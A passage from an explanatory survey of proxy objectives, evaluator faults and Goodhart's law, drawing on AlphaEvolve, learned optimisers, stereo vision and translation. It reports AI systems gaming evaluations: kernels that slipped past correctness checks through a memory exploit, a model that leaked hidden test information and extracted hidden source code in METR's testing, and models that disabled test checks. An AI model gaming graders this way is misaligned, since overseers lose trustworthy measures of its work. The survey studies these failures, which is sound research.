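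The known limit of 0.411 made the false scores easy to recognise. On an open problem, a moderately inflated score could be mistaken for a discovery. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on a problem in algebraic geometry, describes the need to detect scores that appeared perfect because the test cases were weak or the scoring was defective.

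A surprising search result can also be correct. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew exactly which pairs of coefficients made an inequality about polynomials true. They asked AlphaEvolve for polynomials that would rule out all the other pairs, and it failed to rule out some just outside the expected region. The researchers had overlooked a consequence of requiring each polynomial's roots to sum to zero, although the failure at first looked like a search error. They conjectured two stronger inequalities, which Tang later proved.

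Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to prepare a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), however, describes experts who spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scoring rules that would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

An evaluator can score each test case correctly but include too few cases. In the programming contests that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, a program's public score comes from one set of test cases and its final score from a private set. When they rescored the winning programs on the private tests, they found that two of the four search systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. In one contest, ShinkaEvolve improved its public score but lost 1,610 rating points on the private tests, while another system gained 1,606.

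Random variation in the scores creates a similar error. Gideoni and colleagues searched for programs that answer competition mathematics questions by calling a language model repeatedly. The programs' accuracy fell by more than 10% between validation and test questions. The accuracy of majority voting, which takes the model's most common answer over several attempts, fell by only about 5% and was higher on the test than that of any program the searches had found.

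Luck could explain a good part of the difference. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that measuring accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points would take more than 60 attempts at each question, but the searches used about three. The standard deviation shrinks with the square root of the number of attempts, so with three attempts it would be about 0.5 × √20, or 2.2 points. If 50 programs were equally good, the highest-scoring one would on average score about five points above its true accuracy.

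### Fast GPU kernels and self-reported results

A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a graphics processor (GPU). Pelleriti and colleagues note that running time provides a tight reward signal in the search for faster kernels. But a fast kernel is useful only if its output is correct, so the evaluator must check both speed and correctness.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced its AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write kernels, and claimed that these ran 10 to 100 times as fast as standard PyTorch code. Outside analysts could not confirm the speed-ups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's later statement that the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code". In a number of cases, this let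 kernels avoid the correctness check, so the claimed range isn't a reliable measure of their speed. Such an exploit can arise, for example, if the right answer is still in memory when a kernel runs. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, adds that some of the kernels were bogus, though it found other results impressive.

Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve made a matrix-multiplication kernel 23% faster and that the time needed to train Gemini, Google's language model, fell by 1%. The figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time, so the drop in training time gives the kernel result some support. Google DeepMind also reports that a scheduling rule from AlphaEvolve had been in use for over a year and recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity on average. Both results concern the intended objective, but they are the company's own measurements.

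*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which had language models rebuild old scientific and engineering software, reports a wider set of faults. The researchers found 28 defects in their own tests, including 24 false negatives and two false positives. If these terms have their usual meaning, most of the errors rejected good work. A search gains nothing from false negatives, but it can exploit a single false positive repeatedly.

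One of their simulation tasks called for a conservative scheme, a numerical method that keeps a total such as mass constant. An earlier version of the paper claimed that three "exact" checks proved that the programs contained genuine conservative schemes. The researchers withdrew the claim after they renamed one output in a minimal program, without changing its numerical logic, and the program passed every check. In a chip-layout task in the same suite, the tests recomputed the wire length from the layout and compared it with the reported figure, but the simulation task had no such safeguard. The strongest programs did contain real numerical methods, so some of the work may have been good even though the checks could not prove it.

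### One model, three time horizons

Faulty evaluators also distort measurements of what a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a person would need to do it. It tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

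In its post of 26 June, METR (2026) reports that it detected more cheating by the model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

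| Treatment of runs with detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in both. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the upper limit rises to more than five years of 40-hour weeks. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

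Each treatment rests on a doubtful assumption. Counting a cheating run as a failure ignores that the model might have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success treats an exploit as proof of the skill the task was meant to test. Cheating that METR failed to detect would count as success under all three. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR based its judgement that the model was not far beyond its competitors on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

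NIST, the US standards agency, attributes the problem to a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the test implements it. Its examples include models disabling the checks in a software test. In a security benchmark that requires models to exploit a particular vulnerability, some crashed the target server instead. NIST classed 4.8% of attempts on that benchmark as gaming the grader.

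### Proofs and exact checks

A proof checker such as Lean leaves much less room for these faults. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so an accepted proof settles the question if the formal theorem expresses it correctly. By contrast, a test suite checks finitely many cases, and a timer measures speed on particular inputs and hardware.

Georgiev and colleagues used both kinds of check on Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction. They worked in spaces whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a prime p. The goal was a small set for infinitely many primes, but the evaluator could only average the sizes for a selection of them. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

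p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points for every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Deep Think, another Google system, derived a proof, and AlphaProof turned it into one that Lean could check. The gain over the earlier bound was small, but the result no longer depended on which primes the evaluator had tested. In four dimensions, the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

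People still have to choose the right statement to prove. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) assigns this task to the mathematician, along with generalising from a pattern in the test cases to a theorem. Proving the wrong statement is an error in the objective, even if a machine has carefully checked the proof.

An exact check need not guide the whole search. For the touching spheres in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve minimised

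loss = sum over pairs of spheres of max(0, 2 − d)

where d is the distance between their centres and each sphere has radius 1. A loss of exactly zero means that no spheres overlap. Rounding usually keeps a computer from reaching zero, so the researchers accepted a loss below about 10⁻²⁰ and then used a mathematical argument to show that a true solution lay nearby. In another problem, which asks how many cylinders can all touch one another, simply counting contacts would have matched the goal. A score based on the distances between cylinders worked better because it rewarded partial progress.

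*Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) also separates the search from the check. The exponent ω describes how quickly the work of multiplying two n × n matrices must grow with n. AlphaEvolve modified an optimisation program that ran for about five hours on one GPU and returned an upper bound on ω. The researchers then rounded the solution to fractions and recalculated the bound in exact arithmetic, rounding each logarithm in the safe direction. The certified bound therefore holds even if rounding errors misled the search.

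*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that this kind of discovery is possible only in fields that have evaluators. Some engineering goals partly meet this condition. When AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary parts from an arithmetic circuit for a Google chip, engineers could verify that the new circuit still computed the right results. But they have to measure a working chip to find out how much time or power such a change saves.

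## Why lower cost helped in some cases and not in others

Each row of the table shows one comparison from one of the six cases. The change in the proxy comes first, followed by the change in a measure of the goal.

| Optimiser and comparison | Proxy | Change in cost | Change in the goal measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human motion: Optimus with basin hopping, against the small Adafactor MLP | Motion loss | 57% lower | Position error 37% lower |
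| Atomic clusters: Learn2Hop on 75 atoms, against basin hopping with equal steps | Lennard-Jones energy | Best energy 4.1 eV lower | The same, because this energy is the goal |
| Neural networks: VeLO on OGBG, against Nesterov momentum | Training loss | 54% lower | Validation loss 13% higher |
| Chip placement: Google's pre-trained policy on 45-nanometre BlackParrot, against a human expert | Wire length, density and congestion | 23% lower | Total negative slack 4.6 times as large |
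| Traffic: reinforcement learning, against human-like driving | Average speed | Speed higher | Commuting cost 25 times as high |
| Mathematics: AlphaEvolve on the second autocorrelation inequality, against its own first result | Computed bound | Bound raised from 0.896 to 0.961 | The same, because the bound is the goal |

These rows are examples, not averages, and several cases include comparisons that had the opposite result. On some chips, the placement with the lower proxy cost also had better timing. AlphaEvolve found functions with impossibly high scores when its evaluator was faulty.

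The traffic figures come from Laidlaw and colleagues, who define the true reward as the negative of total commute time, so scores closer to zero are better. Human-like driving scored about −2,280, and reinforcement learning with average speed as the only reward scored about −57,380. Training on the true reward reached about −930, so the optimiser was able to improve the traffic, and it failed in the other run because average speed was the wrong proxy.

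In the three rows where the goal improved, the cost either was the goal or stayed close to it over the solutions the search reached. In the other three, the cost left out something important: performance on new molecules, the slowest signal paths on the chip, or the driver waiting on the ramp. Whether the optimiser was learned explains much less. Simulated annealing, a classical method, had the lowest proxy cost on the chip in the table but the worst timing.

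### A guarantee when the error is small everywhere

Suppose the cost and the intended loss use the same scale and never differ by more than ε:

|f(x) − U(x)| ≤ ε for every x

Take two solutions, a and b, and let the cost of b be lower by more than 2ε, so that f(b) < f(a) − 2ε. Then

U(b) ≤ f(b) + ε < f(a) − ε ≤ U(a)

and b is also better by the intended loss. If the gap in cost is smaller than 2ε, errors in opposite directions at a and b can reverse the order. A similar argument shows that the exact minimiser of f has an intended loss within 2ε of the best possible, so even a perfect search could do only limited harm.

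The bound must hold for every x, but designers usually estimate ε from solutions they already have, and the search may end somewhere else. In the tests of machine-learned potentials by Marcial and colleagues, the errors in ranking competing crystals were 3 to 22 meV per atom. A chemist who took 22 as ε would trust any gain above 44. Yet the false crystals of silver perchlorate appeared to be at least 157 meV per atom better than the accepted one. Laidlaw and colleagues reject a fixed bound as a general assumption because, in many realistic cases, the proxy and the true reward differ by arbitrarily large amounts in certain states.

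A small error at each step can also become a large error over a whole run. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can get a large reward M at a terminal goal, but then spends a long time in an ordinary state. The agent can also wait at an instrumental goal, which is useful only on the way to the terminal one. The proxy reward is the same as the true reward, except that it gives M/20 for each step at the instrumental goal.

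Suppose the largest reward, M, is 100 and each visit to the terminal goal takes 100 steps in total. Pursuing that goal earns an average of 1 per step. Waiting earns 5 per step by the proxy but 0 by the true reward, so a strong optimiser waits. The proxy's error is only a twentieth of M, but it is five times the best true average.

### How selection favours flattering errors

As with the machine-learned potentials, a candidate may owe its high score partly to an error in the proxy. A simple model shows how much of the gain survives. Let higher scores be better, and let

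proxy value = true value + error

where the true value and the error are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Draw n candidates and keep the one with the highest proxy value.

| Candidates (n) | Proxy value of the winner | True value of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

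The entries are averages over many repetitions. The true value is always half the proxy value because the two parts have the same distribution. Given only their sum, there is no reason to expect one to be larger than the other. With unequal variances, the true share is

variance of true value / (variance of true value + variance of error)

so an error with nine times the variance would leave a tenth of the apparent gain.

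The error averages zero for random candidates but 2.3 for the winner among 1,000. Stronger search therefore makes the score a less reliable estimate, even though the chosen solution keeps getting better. No case in the table shows over-optimisation, so a widening gap between proxy and goal is not enough to show that the search has gone too far.

### When large errors are common

The halving depends on the normal distribution, which makes very large errors extremely rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x.

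A proxy value of 10 can come from a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or from a true value of 0 and an error of 10. If the true value and the error are both normally distributed, the even split is about 70 billion times as likely. If the true value is still normal but the probability density of large errors falls as 1/x³, the combination with no true value is about 34,000 times as likely as the even split.

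For a large proxy value p, the average true value in this second model is about 3/p. This gives 0.3 at a proxy value of 10 and 0.03 at 100, compared with 5 and 50 in the normal model. A moderate search still finds candidates somewhat better than average, but a very strong one mostly finds candidates with enormous errors.

Kwa and colleagues prove the general result under four assumptions:

- The true value and the error are independent.
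- The true value has a finite mean.
- The error is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed.
- The tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter than the tail of the error.

As the required score rises without limit, the average true value of the candidates that meet it then returns to the average over all candidates, so the search does no better on average than picking a candidate at random. If the error's tail is instead light enough and the true value has no upper limit, the average true value of those candidates grows without limit.

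Heavy tails also weaken the KL penalty that developers use to keep a language model near its starting policy. Suppose the starting policy scores above t with probability 1/t². Raising the chance of a score above 10,000 from one in 100 million to one in 1,000 adds at least 10 to the average score, but the KL divergence is only about 0.01. By comparison, keeping the better of two samples gives a divergence of 0.19. The theorem proves that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them.

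The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appear to be light-tailed. Scores from a 7-billion-parameter model on ordinary generated text were roughly normal. The researchers also searched for strings of tokens with unusually high scores, but using the best string 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence above 13. They could not search every string, so the evidence is only suggestive.

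If the errors had light tails and were independent of the true value, the decline that Gao and colleagues measured in their experiments on reward models would not occur. Kwa and colleagues think the errors probably depend on the true value, V. In one of their examples, V is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. This proxy is right on average at every V and has light tails. But the highest scores come almost entirely from candidates with V between −1 and 1, so the gain stops. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of V as 0. A direct calculation gives 1, the upper end of the range, which does not change the conclusion.

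*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) also drops the assumption of independence. In one of its models, the goal G follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and large errors tend to occur where G is small. Working through that model gives an average G of 0.2 for an error of 10 and 0.02 for an error of 100. Both are below the mean of 1, so selection leaves the goal worse than no selection would. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "weak" for optimisation that becomes useless and "strong" for optimisation that becomes harmful. The traffic case is strong, because the action that raised the average speed also stopped a car indefinitely.

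### When the cost leaves something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why errors and true values might be linked in this way. It describes a state of the world by L attributes, and people want more of each one. A resource constraint limits how much of everything is possible, and each attribute has a minimum value. The proxy increases with some of the attributes and ignores the rest.

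If the optimisation settles, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest value. If one were still above its minimum, the optimiser could lower it further and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes, which would raise the proxy.

One of their examples is a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and well-being of the community. The intended utility is the sum of the four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and quality, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with the values in the first row below. The numbers are illustrative.

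| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Intended utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6, 6 | 6 | 18 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, an extra unit of revenue uses less of the budget than an extra unit of diversity, so moving resources towards the proxy helps. Once all four are equal, that advantage is gone. Any further move in the same direction does harm, even though the proxy has the right sign on everything it includes.

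The loss in this example stops when diversity and well-being reach zero, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem covers cases where the loss can go much further. They assume that, for any level of utility, the feasible states with at least that much utility form a compact set. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under that assumption, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy for long enough takes utility below any chosen level, provided some omitted attribute can fall far enough.

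They also prove that, near the starting state, raising the proxy raises the utility as well if the proxy contains the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use and the optimiser doesn't waste resources. A designer who updates the proxy often enough can repeat such steps. This favours short searches with regular revision of the cost function over one long search with a fixed one.

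In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) reach the related conclusion that an optimised agent puts too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation leaves out. Their five axioms include limited resources and an evaluation that covers only some aspects of quality. They also include effective optimisation, so the result does not cover a weak search.

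Chip placement looks like a case of this kind, since AutoDMP's gains on ariane133 worsened timing, which its cost did not include. The comparison is loose, however, because nobody has checked whether chip design satisfies either theorem's assumptions.

### Why almost every proxy is exploitable somewhere

A designer might hope for a simpler cost that never ranks two solutions in the wrong order. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if there are no two policies where one scores higher on the proxy and the other scores higher on the true reward. An unhackable proxy is the opposite of an objective that is misspecified in the strict sense.

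In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic scores higher under it than cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

The first proxy becomes hackable too if the robot can clean a room with some probability. Cleaning the attic half the time earns 0.5 under this proxy and always cleaning the kitchen earns 0, but the true rewards are 0.5 and 1.

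Skalse and colleagues prove that the same happens in general. If the set of policies contains an open set, meaning that any small enough change to some policy gives another policy in the set, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof relies on expected reward being a linear function of how often a policy visits each situation and takes each action there. Two linear functions that agree on the direction of every small change must have parallel slopes. Limiting the set to policies with nearly the best proxy reward does not help, because the smaller set still contains an open set.

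They prove that for a finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that ranks the policies differently from the intended reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition to the original theorem: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If they do, any non-constant reward gives either the same ranking or its reverse. The paper also extends the impossibility result to agents that plan with an imperfect model of their environment, and finds that the reassuring result for finite sets has no counterpart for these agents.

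Skalse and colleagues stress that their impossibility result does not mean a hackable proxy will be hacked. One misranked pair anywhere makes a proxy hackable, even if no search would ever find that pair. The proof also relies on a linear structure that the energy of a cluster or the loss of a neural network does not have.

### How far a search can safely go

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same linear structure to explain why the true reward often rises before it falls. They represent a policy as a point in a region with flat walls, and each reward as a direction in that space. Optimising the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it hits a wall, then along the wall. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both rewards improve until the policy hits the wall, but moving along the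 wall may then lower the true reward while the proxy keeps rising.

In a made-up two-dimensional example, the true reward is x and the proxy is x + 2y, so their directions are about 63 degrees apart. The walls limit the region to x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ −1 and y ≥ −1.

| Point (x, y) | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| First wall (1, 2) | 5 | 1 |
| Final corner (−1, 4) | 7 | −1 |

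Karwowski and colleagues derive a rule for stopping in time. The designer needs an upper bound θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The search should stop when

gain in proxy / distance moved < sin(θ) × length of the proxy's direction vector

The proxy's vector, (1, 2), has length 2.24, so with θ at 63 degrees the threshold is 2.0. The proxy rises by 2.24 per unit of distance in the first stretch but only 0.71 during the slide, which is below the threshold, so the search stops at the wall. A designer who knew that the angle was at most 18 degrees could let the search continue, because every true reward within that angle of the proxy still rises during the slide. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance keeps shrinking, as it does for steepest ascent, the rule gives the best worst-case result of any stopping point in the run.

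In simulations on small grids and random environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. That percentage depends on how the researchers generated the proxies, so it can't be used to estimate how often the problem arises in practice. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost 10% to 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as any possible true reward within the angle could fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising.

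Laidlaw and colleagues need a different piece of information, the correlation r between the proxy and the true reward over the situations and actions of a starting policy. If r is positive and the new policy does nothing that the starting policy never did, they prove that

true gain ≥ (1/r) × { proxy gain − √( (1 − r²) χ² ) }

with each gain measured in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy. The χ² divergence is the measure of changed behaviour behind their penalty.

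If r is 0.8, then √(1 − r²) is 0.6. With a χ² of 1, a proxy gain of one standard deviation guarantees a true gain of at least half a standard deviation. In the earlier example of rare situations, the proxy must gain more than about 1.9 standard deviations to guarantee any true gain when χ² is about 9.8, and more than 6 when χ² is 100.

The two results are closely related. A correlation r is the cosine of an angle and √(1 − r²) is its sine, so both results require the proxy to gain enough relative to the distance moved. The bound on the true gain may be negative for every reachable policy, so it doesn't guarantee that an improvement is possible. A designer also needs some measurements of the true reward to estimate r.

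Two later papers build on the correlation idea. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against every reward sufficiently correlated with the true one, instead of a single proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the proxy with feedback and proves that a policy optimal for the repaired proxy earns at least as much true reward as the reference policy.

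### Costs tuned to a weak solver

A cost can also give good results because the optimiser is weak. In *Optimal Cost Design for Model Predictive Control*, Jain, Chan and colleagues (2021) designed such costs on purpose. In model predictive control, a robot plans a few steps ahead, takes the first step and plans again. Their simulated car planned five steps ahead on a drive of 15 or 20 steps, and it improved each plan only by local gradient descent.

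The researchers knew the true cost C of the whole drive but gave the planner a substitute, C′. They chose C′ by driving the car with up to 85 sets of weights and keeping the set whose actual drive had the lowest cost under C. Because they scored the actual drive, the score included the effects of all the planner's errors.

| Driving problem | Planner's weakness | Main change in C′ | Fall in true cost |
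|---|---|---|---|
| A slow car ahead in the same lane | Sees too few steps ahead | Penalises staying in the centre of the lane | 86% |
| A car in the way of a move to the right | Gets stuck in a local minimum | Lowers the collision penalty and raises the cost of being far from the right lane | 24% |
| A car ahead that may move to either side | Ignores its own later replanning | Penalises slowness more and the lane line less | 49% |

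C′ describes what people want less accurately than C does, because it gives less weight to avoiding collisions. It works because the planner's search errors and the errors in C′ partly cancel. It also worked from new starting positions, though in the third problem Jain and colleagues needed to tune it on more than five starting positions.

This suggests that a cost like C′ could stop working well with a better solver. A planner that searched all possible routes might accept a collision that C′ penalises too lightly. Jain and colleagues did not test C′ with a stronger solver. The closest evidence is from the first problem, where they added a learned estimate of what happens after the fifth step. True cost was then 80% lower, compared with 86% for C′ alone. The difference fits the inference, but it is small and the paper does not present it as a test.

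Neural-network training offers better evidence, because the data augmentation that suited AdamW was too weak for Huang and colleagues' learned optimisers. But not every tuned cost has this weakness. Jain and colleagues note that a designer could, in theory, use the distance from the best possible controls as the cost. A stronger solver would then only follow those controls more closely, but the designer would already have to know them.

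### Whether it matters that the optimiser was learned

None of the theorems above depends on where the search rule came from. Training can still matter, because it affects which solutions the search reaches.

A learned optimiser might keep the search near ordinary solutions, where the cost is usually most accurate. Metz and colleagues scored their optimiser on validation loss, and its success is evidence that meta-training can supply information about the goal. A rule scored on the cost alone might gain similar protection, but this is conjecture. Such a rule may have learned to move towards the kinds of solution that were good on its training problems, and so avoid a false minimum elsewhere.

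Meta-training could also train the rule to exploit a recurring fault in the cost. Suppose one search habit always reaches an energy of −10. Another usually reaches −9.9, but one run in 100 falls into a false minimum at −50. The second habit averages −10.3, so meta-training on average energy would select it, although it does worse in 99 runs out of 100 and the low energy in the remaining run is false. Learn2Hop's training would have been vulnerable to this if its energy formula had contained false minima, because it counted only reductions in the final energy.

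The optimiser would not need to represent the fault. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that repeatedly keeping high-scoring outputs can be enough to concentrate a model on its evaluator's mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) hypothesises that a score which gives good and bad behaviour the same value creates blind spots that training pushes policies into. Both papers concern language models, so they support the idea for meta-trained optimisers only by analogy.

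The closest direct evidence is the version of Metz and colleagues' optimiser scored on training loss, which had poor test loss. It may have learned to make updates that favour memorising the training examples. But it was also better at lowering training loss, which could explain the poor test loss on its own. Nobody appears to have separated the two explanations by comparing optimisers that reach the same cost, some trained with the fault present and some without it.

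## How to detect a misspecified objective

The one-dimensional example at the start showed that costs alone are not enough to tell whether the objective is wrong, so each test below also needs other information.

| Test | What it needs besides the cost |
|---|---|
| Compare costs with a known good solution | One solution that people already trust |
| Score solutions on a held-out measure | A second measure without the cost's faults |
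| Raise the optimisation strength in steps | A held-out measure and a search of adjustable strength |
| Compare unlike optimisers | Two or more search methods, and someone who can judge how their solutions differ |
| Flag unusual behaviour | A trusted policy, or some idea of what the designers had in mind |

### Comparing costs with a known good solution

Let g be a solution people trust and x̂ the one the optimiser returned. The test compares their costs, f(g) and f(x̂), which takes one extra evaluation of f.

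- If f(g) is lower, the optimiser missed a better solution, which is a search error.
- If f(g) is higher and x̂ is the worse solution, the objective is misspecified by definition. A stronger optimiser would never return g, because x̂ already costs less. It might land on some other good solution, but only by luck.

Researchers in stereo vision have used this test for more than twenty years. A stereo program receives two photographs taken side by side. Near objects shift more between the photographs than distant ones, so the program can recover depth by choosing a shift for every pixel. The usual energy is

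E = sum over pixels of (mismatch in brightness at the chosen shift) + λ × sum over neighbouring pixels of (penalty for different shifts)

Tappen and Freeman (2003), in *Comparison of Graph Cuts with Belief Propagation for Stereo*, minimised the same energy with two methods. Graph cuts repeatedly solve a smaller problem exactly, such as which pixels should switch to a particular shift. Belief propagation passes numerical messages between neighbouring pixels to work out the best shift for each. Graph cuts reached lower energies, but their depth maps were not necessarily more accurate. Szeliski, Zabih and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparative Study of Energy Minimization Methods for Markov Random Fields*, point out that both methods also reached lower energies than the true depth map.

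In *Globally optimal solutions for energy minimization in stereo vision*, Meltzer, Yanover and Weiss (2005) removed the search error by finding the global minimum for standard image pairs, which took about 30 minutes. According to Szeliski and colleagues, graph cuts had reached energies 0.018% to 3.6% above that minimum and belief propagation 3.4% to 30% above it, yet the global minimum was no more accurate than either.

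One fault in this energy is that it requires a match for every pixel, although some pixels are visible in only one photograph. Kolmogorov and Rother (2006), in *Comparison of energy minimization algorithms for highly connected graphs*, used an energy that allows for hidden pixels. The table gives energies in thousands for the three image pairs where they could calculate the energy of the true depth map. The figures in brackets are the percentages of visible pixels whose shift was wrong by more than one pixel. TRW is a variant of belief propagation that also calculates a lower bound on the energy.

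| Image pair | Belief propagation | TRW | Graph cuts | True depth map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sawtooth | −2,020 (3.43) | −2,065 (0.65) | −2,071 (0.56) | −2,027 |
| Venus | −2,021 (10.31) | −2,109 (1.55) | −2,118 (1.20) | −2,069 |
| Map | −3,374 (1.21) | −3,407 (0.58) | −3,460 (0.38) | −3,410 |

With this energy, the ranking by energy matches the ranking by error in every row and on the three other image pairs in the study. The energy still fails the strict test, because graph cuts find a depth map with lower energy than the true one each time. Kolmogorov and Rother argue that stereo is inherently ambiguous, so no energy function can have the correct answer as its minimum in every case. A blank wall, for example, looks much the same at many different shifts. It is therefore more informative to measure how far the energy falls below that of the true map than to check only whether it does.

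The table also shows why passing the test does not prove that an objective is correctly specified. A pass means only that the optimiser used did not find a bad solution with a lower objective value than g. Someone who had only belief propagation would have found that the true depth map had lower energy than the optimiser's solution on all three pairs, and would have blamed the search. The two stronger methods found solutions with lower energy than the true depth map, which belief propagation had missed.

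Small inaccuracies in g can produce a false alarm. In the Lennard-Jones formula, a pair of atoms at the ideal distance has an energy of −ε, but a pair 10% closer has only −0.22ε. A measured structure with errors of that size would look much worse than it is. Running a short downhill search from g and using the minimum it reaches corrects for this. If that minimum is far from g and clearly a worse solution, the objective is wrong even close to a good solution.

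### Empty translations

A more extreme failure occurs in machine translation. A neural translation system assigns a probability to each word, given the source sentence and the words so far, and the score of a translation is the product of these probabilities. The system usually searches for translations with beam search, which builds them word by word and keeps only the k most probable beginnings, where k is the beam size.

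Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, replaced beam search with an exact search in neural machine translation. A translation's probability is the product of its words' probabilities, so adding a word can never raise it. The search can therefore discard any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output was an empty one. Beam search missed the most probable output in most cases, even with a beam of 100.

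An empty output can be more probable than a full translation. If each word of a 20-word translation has a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of about 0.0008, so an empty output with a probability of 0.001 would score higher. The empty output is clearly worse, even without a reference translation to compare it with, so this version of the test works without a known g.

Ordinary translations looked good because the search error hid the objective error. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that these translation systems need "just the right amount of beam search errors". They also ran an exact search limited to translations of at least a minimum length, and the results suggested that simple corrections, such as dividing the score by the length, were unlikely to solve the problem.

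The test shows that the objective is wrong, but not which part is wrong. The probabilities may be inaccurate, or the most probable output may be the wrong thing to look for. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida and Goyal, 2023) argues that even a perfectly accurate model can have a bad most-probable output if its training data contain a little noise. Suppose one training example in 1,000 has an empty translation by mistake, and a sentence has thousands of acceptable translations, none with a probability above 0.0005. A model that matched the training data exactly would rank the empty output first. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) therefore warns against attributing a bad result to the model before ruling out that the training data already imply it.

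Yoshida and Goyal then searched for the most probable output of a given length. For both translation models and general language models, these outputs were more fluent and relevant than the most probable outputs overall. The models they tested included several variants of LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters. Fixing the length does not remove every kind of bad output, and they could not use exact search to address the rest. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024), a survey of how language models produce text, still lists degenerate output as a general tendency of searches for the most probable sequence. These exact searches are only weak evidence about today's much larger models.

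When no trusted solution exists, another system's candidates can sometimes take its place. In *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance* (2017), translation model B chooses from a list of translations that system A produced. A choice better than the translation B found by its own search is the paper's sign that B's search was at fault. But A's list may lack the bad translations that B scores highly, so B's scores for the two translations also need to be compared. The search failed if B scores the better translation higher than its own output, and the objective is at fault if B scores it lower.

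### Scoring solutions on a held-out measure

The second test scores the optimiser's solutions on a measure that the search did not use. Examples from earlier sections are test loss for neural networks, DFT energies for atomic structures and private test cases for programs. It is hard to find a measure whose errors differ from those of the cost.

Drug designers often have no such measure except a laboratory experiment. They train a model to predict whether a molecule will act on a certain protein, then search for molecules with high predicted activity. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, built control models to check this search. They divided the known molecules into two halves and trained three classifiers:

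- an optimisation model, trained on the first half, whose score the search raises
- a model control, trained on the same half from a different random seed
- a data control, trained on the second half

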